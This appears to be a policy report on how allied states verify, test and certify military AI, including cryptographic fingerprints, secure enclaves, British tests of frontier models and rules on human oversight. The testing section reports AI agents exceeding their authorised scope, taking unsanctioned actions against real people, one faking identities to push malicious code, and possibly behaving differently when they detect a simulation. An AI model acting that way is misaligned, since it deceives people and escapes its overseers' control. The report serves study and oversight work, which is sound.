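An ally needs the model file to compute the file's fingerprint. If the model stays on the builder's computers, the ally can send it a fixed set of queries and compare the answers with those from the audit. The comparison has to be statistical, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different computers. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this kind in their second level, which they expected to be ready by about the middle of 2026.

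**Tamper-evident logs** use the same calculation. Each new entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in Wednesday's. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later entry, so the builder should send its ally the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the missions in the log, but if the two governments investigate an accident, the ally can confirm that nobody has rewritten the record since the ally received the fingerprint.

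Chaining a log's entries together cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody recorded. It is simple to do for one system's log but much harder to do reliably across all of a company's computers, which Brundage and colleagues place at their fourth level.

**Joint testing in a closed facility** relies more on locked rooms and agreements than on mathematics. The builder brings the model, and the ally brings test pictures the builder has never seen. Staff from both countries run the tests on a computer with no outside connection, wipe it afterwards, and leave with only the results they agreed to release. An overall accuracy figure would reveal little, but the ally would also need the false-positive and false-negative rates for each important condition.

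Governments could arrange controlled inspections now. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which "clean teams" study confidential records in isolation from anyone who could exploit them, and to regulators' own test sites for food, medical devices and car emissions. Inspections would mainly require staff time and preparation. Inspectors may still remember what they saw, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see.

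**Secure hardware** can keep the model and the test pictures secret even from the people running the test. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read.

1. The builder loads the encrypted model into the enclave.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of everything in the enclave and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
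3. The ally checks the signature with the manufacturer, and compares the fingerprint with the one for the approved version.
4. The ally sends its test pictures in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
5. The enclave runs the model and releases only the results that both sides have agreed on.

The ally now has good evidence of which model produced the results, though it has not seen the model and the builder has not seen the pictures. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on enclaves in Nvidia chips. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials have covered only small systems not in production. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

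An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. At the fourth level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. A European ally that used Nvidia's enclaves to check an American system would be relying on one American company to vouch for another.

**Cryptographic proofs** would remove the need to trust the chip. The builder first gives its ally a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each output, the builder's computer then generates a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights, applied to a particular input, gave that output. The ally checks the proof with its own calculation and learns nothing else about the weights. A builder that had secretly switched models could not, in practice, produce a valid proof.

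With such a proof, a headquarters could confirm that the approved version had produced the report about the launcher, but not that the photograph was genuine or that the object was really a launcher. The method is also the least mature of the five. Charnock and colleagues judge that both zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

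For most allies, signed fingerprints and a closed test are the best place to start. They guard against likely problems, such as an untested update or a detector that fails in snow, and they use methods that governments already understand. Enclaves and proofs are more valuable if an ally suspects deliberate substitution, or if the secrets are too sensitive for even a small joint team to see.

### British tests of American models

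AISI, part of the British government, is an example of one state examining AI developed in another. In its first two years, it studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems. OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary. AISI also refers to memoranda of understanding between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Both sides can gain from such work. AISI has argued that state evaluators can bring knowledge of national-security risks to their tests, and the companies learn about weaknesses they may have missed.

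AISI gets more access than an ordinary customer. In its *Incident Report*, the institute calls itself a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off the filters developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It runs the AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in its own research environment. Its evaluators also examined GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning. All of this still counts as black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' classification.

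Evaluators often have little time. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under a European Union code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. When AISI tested how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra, it could not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. OpenAI published these limitations alongside AISI's findings, so readers can judge how far to rely on the findings.

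In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. The network was well protected, and AISI had not planted a way through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

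Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median time and cost of a successful run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reports that the best model in its April tests had taken over an easier network in only three of ten attempts.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team responding to attacks. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services from the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but AISI thinks the models could do better with improved tools, larger budgets or a human guide.

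According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model and that the public version has stricter safeguards. AISI's result is therefore good evidence of the model's capabilities, but not of what a customer could get the public version to do.

Twelve runs were enough for AISI's purpose because a single success proves that a model can do something. Twelve successes in a row also show, with 95 percent confidence, that its success rate on this network is at least 78 percent (since 0.78^12 is about 0.05). An ally more often wants to know that a system will not do something, which takes far more testing. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $500,000 at $168 each.

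A foreign evaluator can also find problems that the builder's tests miss. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Both findings may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have behaved differently if it noticed it was in a simulation.

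Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents with open internet access in one of AISI's tests took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI said it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it kept the internet off for Zero Energy. Before handing an ally a system with its safeguards off, a builder state has good reason to ask how the ally will contain it.

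### Why a classified system is harder to examine

OpenAI sells the use of its models to the public, so letting AISI query one a little earlier gives away few secrets. But a classified target detector's answers are sensitive, because they reveal how well the builder's sensors work and which kinds of camouflage work against them. The ally's test pictures are sensitive too, because they show what its satellites can see and which targets it expects to face.

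A company can also agree to a test by signing a contract. For a classified system, several intelligence agencies, perhaps including a third country's, may have supplied the training data, and each may have a say in who examines the system. Outside researchers can try AISI's methods on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but only a small cleared group could repeat a test of a secret detector. The argument that secrecy and verification conflict is therefore much stronger for military systems than for commercial ones.

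Allies have some advantages over a company and a foreign institute. They already have cleared staff, secure buildings and long experience of keeping one another's secrets. A target detector also has a much narrower job than a general-purpose language model, so it is easier to define failure and collect suitable test pictures.

For the launcher detector, the builder could first share its documents with the sensor details removed. A joint team could then run several thousand of the ally's own pictures through version 4.2 in a closed facility, and the builder could sign a fingerprint of the tested version. The ally would never see the weights or the training pictures, but it would know how often the detector failed on the ally's terrain. If it later received only reports and not the model, it would have to trust the builder that version 4.2 had produced them, unless each report came with an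 attestation or a proof.

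## Can one state accept another state's certificate?

A joint test in a closed facility takes money, time and staff with security clearances. If each of NATO's 32 members fielded one AI system and every other member checked it separately, the alliance would need 992 checks (32 × 31). If members accepted one another's certificates, which are signed statements that a system meets a stated standard, it would need only 32. A state that accepts a certificate relies on the issuer's check instead of making its own, so it needs to know what the standard covers and how well the issuer tests.

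### When principles differ

Allies that share NATO's six principles also have principles of their own. Ethical interoperability means that a system that meets the builder state's principles also meets the relying state's. It can fail even when the machines exchange data perfectly, and even within one government. In a 2020 US Army exercise, AI reportedly found targets in satellite images for US intelligence agencies, and the results reached artillery units in under 20 seconds. The Pentagon's AI principles required that people be able to switch off a system that misbehaved. The agencies' principles did not mention this, although their guidance said that someone should have the authority to stop a system. The software could therefore meet the principles of the agencies that ran it without clearly meeting those of the army that fired on its results.

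The problem is harder between governments. Suppose American software analyses satellite images and US forces pass the results to Australian aircraft. Australia wants to know whether the software meets Australian principles, and the United States has to decide how much to disclose.

Technical data, such as accuracy on standard test images, would not be enough, because the same code can be easy or impossible to stop in time, depending on who is watching it and what authority they have. A description of the people and procedures around the software would help, but it would not show whether engineers had tested the system throughout its life or where its components came from, matters that some principles cover. The system's full history would answer nearly every question, but it would reveal so much about American methods and sources that the United States would almost certainly refuse to share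 it.

A proposal from 2022 would avoid this problem by having the builder do the checking:

1. The allies negotiate a list of systems, uses and settings that each of them expects to satisfy its own principles. This is a zone of low dispute.
2. The builder puts its system through its usual internal review.
3. If the system falls within the zone, the builder certifies this to its ally.
4. The ally uses the system, or its outputs, without seeing the history.

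Weather forecasting and software that only sharpens satellite images would probably fall within the zone. The zone concerns the risk of breaking someone's principles, which is different from the risk of harm. Aegis, an American naval air-defence system that several allies operate, can kill people, but its users understand and control it well enough that it might qualify. Software that recommends officers for promotion could be too biased and opaque to qualify, even though it kills nobody.

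For the satellite software, the two governments might agree that the zone covers vehicle detection, as long as an analyst checks each detection and Australia can cut off the feed at once. They might exclude software that picks out individuals by their behaviour. The negotiators would be discussing types of system and use, so they would not have to reveal any real system.

The zone's main weakness is that allies will agree most easily about the systems that worry them least. A zone that covered weather forecasts but no targeting software would save some paperwork but would not help Lynch's commander. Supporters accept that the zone will exclude some systems an ally could properly use, because they consider this better than admitting systems that break an ally's principles.

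### False certificates and sovereign control

Australia would have no direct way to tell whether an American certificate was true. Supporters of the scheme reply that an honest certificate takes little extra work, because the builder has already gathered most of the necessary information for its own review. They add that a state would endanger a valuable relationship by deceiving its ally.

These are good reasons to expect few deliberate lies, but they apply less to mistakes. An American reviewer could misunderstand an Australian principle and sign a false certificate in good faith. A false certificate also threatens the relationship only if someone discovers that it is false, and even then a state that depends heavily on its ally may hesitate to complain.

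Spot checks would probably expose a careless reviewer eventually. Suppose Australia audits one certificate in five, chosen at random, and always recognises a false one. If the United States has issued *k* false certificates, the chance that Australia misses all of them is 0.8^*k*, or 80 percent for one false certificate, 33 percent for five and 11 percent for ten. Because spot checks would probably miss a single false certificate, Australia should always audit the systems whose failure would do the most damage.

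States that demand sovereign control pose a different problem. In 2019, a French defence ministry task force tied trustworthy AI to the government's ability to audit algorithms and their training data. A 2020 report by Australian defence scientists treated sovereign capability as part of trust. A strict demand for sovereign control would rule out almost everything an ally builds. Supporters of self-certification reply that such a demand would also prevent any cooperation on AI, with or without certificates. They add that states usually want control to avoid dependence, so the allies could make guarantees of continued access part of the zone.

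Neither country's later decisions fit the strict reading. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024, and in January 2026 its defence ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI. But the ministry had also chosen the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and France's Orange to build its classified AI supercomputer. France seems to care more about who runs a system and holds its data than about where every part comes from.

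In 2024, Australia named "test and evaluation, certification and systems assurance" as one of seven sovereign priorities for its defence industry. Yet it built the AI for its P-8A aircraft with two allies, and relied on a British drone's detection in an AUKUS trial. Australia evidently works with allies' AI but wants to keep the ability to check it. Under such a policy, an ally's certificate could reduce how much checking Australia does, but Australia would still need people who know how to do it.

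### Security products: recognition with a low ceiling

Governments have accepted one another's certificates for information-security products since the late 1990s. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which has more than 30 members, a licensed laboratory examines a product such as a firewall against an international standard, and a national body certifies the result. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more deeply, not necessarily that it is more secure.

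Members accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4 until 2014, when they lowered the general limit to EAL2. At EAL2, evaluators study the product's design documents, run their own tests and look for weaknesses an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At EAL4, they also examine source code and consider more capable attackers. Deeper evaluations depend more on the skill and judgement of a particular laboratory, so a country has less reason to assume its own laboratory would have reached the same result. Deeper evaluations also cost more and take longer, and members wanted certified products to reach the market quickly.

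Members still accept certificates above EAL2, up to EAL4, if the evaluation follows a "collaborative protection profile". Experts from several countries write each profile together, setting out detailed requirements and checks for one type of product. A smaller group of European states accepted certificates up to EAL7 for smartcards and similar devices. The few laboratories that specialised in these devices compared their methods of attack, so each had a good idea of what the others could find.

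Members can also refuse a certificate on grounds of national security, and they periodically inspect one another's certification bodies. Following this precedent, allies could start with one narrow type of military AI, such as software that detects vehicles in satellite images. They could write a common profile for it, with agreed labels, test conditions and ways to count errors. Comparing results on such a profile would be much easier than comparing two governments' views of what makes a system reliable.

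NATO already uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre assessed the cloud services of the American company Amazon Web Services (AWS) against a NATO security directive, according to a company announcement carried in InfoCom's *Η AWS γίνεται ο πρώτος πάροχος cloud με διαπίστευση NATO Restricted* (2026). NATO then approved the results and published them for all its members. Members can now use the approved services for information marked NATO RESTRICTED, the lowest of NATO's four classification levels, in any AWS region inside a member state. They keep their national security procedures, but AWS expects to complete these faster.

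One state's assessment thus served the whole alliance, because its members had agreed on the directive beforehand and NATO endorsed the result. The limit was again low. The approval concerns only the security of the cloud, so an accredited cloud could still run a detector that mistakes buses for missile launchers. MRU (2026), a Lithuanian university, points out that NATO enforces its rules through accreditation, whereas the European Union relies mainly on conformity assessment, which checks products against the law governing its market.

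### Aircraft before and after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators accept far more from one another, even though errors in their field can kill hundreds of people. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American airliner, its European counterpart, EASA, reviews only selected features before issuing its own approval. Both agencies approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017.

The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. The new aircraft included software called MCAS, which could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for officials to see how the software affected the whole aircraft.

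EASA grounded the 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and on reviewing more of the aircraft than the part that had failed. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. EASA took ten weeks longer and added its own conditions. It continued to accept FAA certificates but became more involved in examining the critical features of American aircraft.

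This history counts against the defence of self-certification. Boeing had the relevant information, and both Boeing and the FAA had a great deal to lose from a bad certificate, but those incentives did not prevent the failure. A certificate still saved EASA from examining every door and seat, so an ally could reasonably accept most of a builder's findings about an AI system and repeat the tests of a few functions. For a weapon, those functions would include telling friendly forces from enemy ones and obeying an order to stop.

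Military allies would also learn of a bad certificate more slowly than aviation regulators do. Air crashes are public, and independent investigators recover the flight recorders and publish their findings. If an AI system picks the wrong target during a secret operation, the state that certified it may be the only one that knows.

### The institutions behind the certificates

A state that accepts a certificate is relying on the testers who produced the evidence. Their position differs from country to country.

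| | Role | Independence | What allies can normally read |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: JSP 936 | A 2024 directive on dependable AI that tells defence organisations how to manage it and requires each to name a responsible senior officer | The Ministry of Defence applies it to its own projects | The directive, but few of the assessments |
| United States: operational test office | Approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether equipment works in realistic conditions | Separate from the armed services and their buyers; reports to the defence secretary and Congress | Public annual reports; classified findings only by agreement |
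| France: defence procurement agency (DGA) | Buys equipment and runs its own technical test centres | Separate from manufacturers, but the same agency manages purchases | Little, unless France shares it |

An ally could learn from JSP 936 which questions a British project team had to answer, but not how well the team answered them. The French agency has its own engineers and test ranges, so it need not depend on a manufacturer's figures, but it may be under pressure to deliver what it has ordered. Congress created the American office in 1983 to avoid that pressure, because the services were testing weapons they wanted to buy. Foreign buyers of the F-35 fighter could read about the aircraft's faults in the office's annual reports.

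In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink by about half, to 46 people, and to stop using contractors. He called the functions to be cut redundant. The armed services still run their own operational tests, and the office had never overseen every AI project, but fewer people outside the services now check their plans and conclusions.

Suppose 80 of every 100 systems that reach a test office are fit for use. The office passes 95 percent of the fit systems and, by mistake, 10 percent of the unfit ones. It therefore certifies 76 fit systems and two unfit ones, so about 3 percent of its certificates are wrong. If the office loses staff and starts to pass 40 percent of the unfit systems, it will certify 76 fit systems and eight unfit ones. Nearly 10 percent of its certificates will then be wrong, but they will look the same to an ally as before.

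Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how far the cuts have changed the real figures. An ally should ask who tested a system, when, and whether anyone outside the programme reviewed the results. If the answers are worse than they were in 2024, the ally has reason to do more of its own testing. A small ally may be unable to, and would then have to choose between accepting a weaker certificate and going without the system.

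### What NATO's review board has produced

A common NATO certificate would make allies less dependent on the quality of each national office. NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, and the board first met on 7 February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The board was due to finish the standard by the end of 2023, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

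Almost three years after that deadline, there is no public sign of the standard. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, still describes the board as the focal point of the alliance's efforts to govern responsible AI, but its timeline records only the start of the work, not its completion. The board may have finished a standard without publishing it, but companies that have not seen it cannot easily design products to meet it.

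Even a finished standard would give an ally only some of the information it wants. The board's mandate, as NATO summarises it, calls for a process standard, which sets out how developers should work. A certificate based on it could show that a team had defined the system's uses, kept records and tested for bias, but not how often the launcher detector fails in snow. NATO's own bodies will have to comply once the board issues the standard, and their project leaders are to periodically assess their own work against the six principles.

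The board's other main product is a toolkit for developers. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, said in 2024 that the Pentagon and NATO had jointly developed a version of the American toolkit and matched it to NATO's principles. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* reported that the NATO version was not public. Johnson hoped such tools would lead to reciprocity. If an ally had certified a model through a process aligned with the American one, he said, "we may not have to run it through our process".

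The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, has since renamed the American original from the Responsible AI Toolkit to the AI Assurance Toolkit. CDAO used to write that the toolkit would help users to address risks and "ethical considerations", but the same sentence now mentions only risks. The toolkit is still a self-evaluation against the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, so the new wording may make little practical difference. But reciprocity depends on the two processes staying aligned, so allies would need to know whether the toolkit's questions have changed too.

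NATO has no mechanism to enforce common AI standards among its members. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* lists this as an obstacle to such standards, along with differences in members' ethics, threat assessments and infrastructure. In its 2024 strategy, NATO acknowledged that it needed to better understand the available testers and certification bodies before it could recommend best practice.

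The alliance has concluded hundreds of voluntary standardisation agreements, on subjects from air defence to data formats, as Military Times noted in its report of Lynch's speech. States often follow these agreements because their forces could not otherwise work together. NATO can also offer rewards. It plans a marketplace for counter-drone equipment that it has tested and found compatible, and "standards of approval" that would make it less risky for members to buy new technology. In March 2026, a NATO test range in Latvia began its first campaign to test uncrewed systems. A manufacturer that wants to sell to 32 countries has a good reason to take part in testing, even if nobody can force it to. These projects may give allies usable test results before the review board issues a certificate.

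### Would another country's testers get the same result?

It makes sense for a state to accept another state's certificate only if its own testers would probably have reached the same conclusion. Government AI institutes have begun to study whether testers from different states reach the same conclusions, using commercial language models, which are easier to share than military systems.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had released. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the model's scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points between institutes. The American and Singaporean teams had even given the model the same eight worked examples.

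The three teams then shared their code and records and found that the gap in scores came from their testing software, not from the model's ability. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answers from its text in different ways. After the teams corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, compared with 96.4 for the United States and 94.8 for the United Kingdom.

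On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote their instructions in different ways.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, without examples | 73.3 |

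If a certificate had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. None of the teams had made a mistake. The American score is what the model can achieve with careful preparation, and the British one is closer to what a hurried user might get. An ally that accepted the American certificate would need to prepare its own users in the same way.

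In early 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The third and largest exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents. Its nine participants included Australia, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. The United States did not take part, although it builds many of the systems its allies might want to certify.

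One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each language, such as handling a request for a forged document or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes with speakers of each language judged the results. The better model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average, and the other in about 23 percent.

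Annotators in the exercise disagreed about what the same output meant. Some saw harm in a record of an agent's actions where others saw none. Some always chose pass or fail, while others more often marked a case as impossible to judge. Even in English, the better model's pass rate is 57.1 percent in the Canadian contribution and 60 percent in the French one, possibly because the two treated unclear cases differently. Because one institute ran the main tests, the exercise did not show whether nine institutes would have obtained the same outputs.

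Automatic judges did not solve this problem. Two other language models assessed the same records and disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually more lenient than people. In one case, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A state that accepted certificates based on automatic judging would need to know how often people had checked the verdicts.

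In the other half of the exercise, the British, Australian and European Commission teams tested two openly available models on 119 cybersecurity puzzles. They first checked that their set-ups matched by running a common baseline of ten attempts at each puzzle. Then each team varied different settings. Raising the randomness of the output made one model less successful but hardly affected the other, so a single standard setting could favour one of them.

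Results also varied between attempts at the same puzzle. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other did so with 39. Two laboratories that made only one attempt at each puzzle could easily have reported different results for the same model, even with identical software. Faults in the test also lowered the scores. One puzzle named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of technical problems in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's.

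Allies could remove many of these differences by writing down the settings, making several attempts and comparing records before they trusted one another's certificates. The three institutes did this and brought their mathematics scores into line in weeks. Disagreements about harm are harder to resolve. Seah and colleagues' annotators, for example, were unsure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Military testers would similarly have to decide whether a system passed if it reported a possible target beside a school. Better software would not settle that question, so their governments would have to agree on the answer before the test began.

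## Whose human oversight applies, and under whose rules?

Even when governments have agreed what a system must do to pass its tests, a person may still have to approve each target it proposes. If the software comes from an ally, that person answers to one country's law while using another country's system. For human oversight to be meaningful, the person must be able to change the outcome.

### What a supervisor needs

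Five conditions have to hold:

- **Information.** The supervisor knows what the system found, what evidence it used and what it ignored.
- **Time.** There is long enough to check the proposal and act on any doubt.
- **Competence.** The supervisor knows the system's usual errors and the law that applies.
- **Authority.** The supervisor may refuse, and superiors will accept a refusal.
- **A working way to stop the system.** An order to stop reaches the machine before it acts.

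If one condition fails, the others may be of little use. An officer with excellent information and full authority cannot stop a drone once the enemy has jammed its radio link. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a scenario that tests all five. At 2:47 a.m., a partner's model recommends a target, with a confidence of 0.94, to an Australian commander. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have watched the target for 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, 30 of which go to the Australian legal adviser.

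| Condition | What the commander has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A confidence score and the partner's analysis | How often such recommendations have been right, and for which version |
| Time | 90 seconds | Time to examine 16 hours of observation |
| Competence | General training in targeting | A procedure for recommendations from a partner's AI |
| Authority | The power to refuse | A published Australian standard for using that power |
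| A way to stop | Withholding approval | Possibly any way to call off the strike afterwards, if the partner's weapon carries it out |

The commander asks the legal adviser whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies, asks the partner's intelligence officer an improvised question, and approves the strike. The strike goes well, but the article attributes this to luck, because the commander had to invent the procedure.

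The partner could have supplied most of the missing information weeks earlier, but time to check each target is harder to provide. If a proper check takes five minutes and the software proposes 60 targets an hour, one supervisor can check 12 of them. A supervisor who must answer all 60 has one minute for each, regardless of the policy on human judgement. To check every target properly, the force would need five supervisors or software that proposed fewer targets.

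Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, similarly told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### What national policies require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to ensure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The text, published with notes by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), covers only weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets to a headquarters may therefore fall outside the directive, even though it can determine what the headquarters looks at.

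In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. But it also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The deadline fell in early September, but Military Times was still citing the 2023 version as the requirement in mid-September.

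A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks that a hurried update could pose to American troops, allies and partners. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgement.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future and the official was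 describing the present. An ally that expects to share a system for ten years has to plan for both forms of oversight.

British wording is closer to American wording than it first appears. The Cove quotes the defence ministry's directive, JSP 936, as requiring "appropriate human oversight". A wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

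Germany has taken a firmer public line. Its 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons operating entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban (Oktenli, 2026, *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*). The coalition parties no longer govern together, so the agreement is evidence of a German political tradition but not necessarily of current policy. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, but gives commanders no guidance on applying these requirements to a partner's recommendation.

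| Country | Official position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | What is appropriate for a given weapon and mission |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" | Whether a person must always choose the target |
| Germany (2021) | No lethal weapons entirely without human control | How much control is enough |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values and proportionate controls | What a commander must do in the scenario above |

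Allies also can't learn much about practice from official wording. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, an ally should ask how a particular system's operators work rather than rely on the directive alone.

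### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners think "appropriate" is too weak a word. Human Rights Watch (2023) describes proposals for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate all others to keep them under such control. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at United Nations talks. The United States rejects the phrase, according to Oktenli, although NATO's expert bodies have used it.

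The objection to the American standard is that a government could decide that very little human judgement is appropriate. The directive does not require a person to approve every target. It can permit a weapon with a human "on the loop", meaning that a supervisor watches and can intervene but does not approve each attack.

Defenders of the American approach reply that a commander can exercise judgement before the weapon acts. The Blaze's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) compares this with how armies already control air defences. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The column would allow autonomous attacks on warships in a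 declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait but require a person to authorise each attack in central Tehran.

The disagreement is largely about whether a decision made in advance can cover what happens later. A commander who allows attacks in a small patch of sea for ten minutes can foresee most of what might enter it. In a city, the same order could be out of date within seconds, for example if a school bus turned into the street. The Directive requires designs that confine an engagement to the time and area the commander intended, but this helps only if both are small enough for what the commander knows to stay accurate.

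Changing the phrase would not settle what supervisors do. Someone who approves 60 proposals an hour has formal control over each one but could still miss most of the errors. The allies also do not agree on which weapons count as autonomous, a problem that *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) examines in American policy. They might make more progress by agreeing on measurable limits, such as the shortest permissible review time, the number of systems one person may supervise, and how quickly an order to stop must take effect.

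### Three thresholds in one chain

These differences become urgent when several allies' machines take part in one attack. Oktenli describes a chain in which one autonomous system detects a target, another draws out its defences and a third strikes. One ally requires a person to authorise each engagement, another allows autonomous engagement within an area that commanders have approved, and a third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. Because the machines exchange data without difficulty, the strike may be over before anyone asks which ally's rule applies.

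Three parties could then be responsible: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for attack. Oktenli argues that the usual answer, that the coalition commander decides, fails here because the chain is designed to run faster than a commander can decide.

Oktenli's proposal has four parts:

1. Before an operation, each participating state declares its threshold in a form that machines can read.
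2. The shared system applies the most restrictive threshold that any participant has declared.
3. The system records which threshold it applied at the moment of action.
4. The allies rehearse disagreements in exercises.

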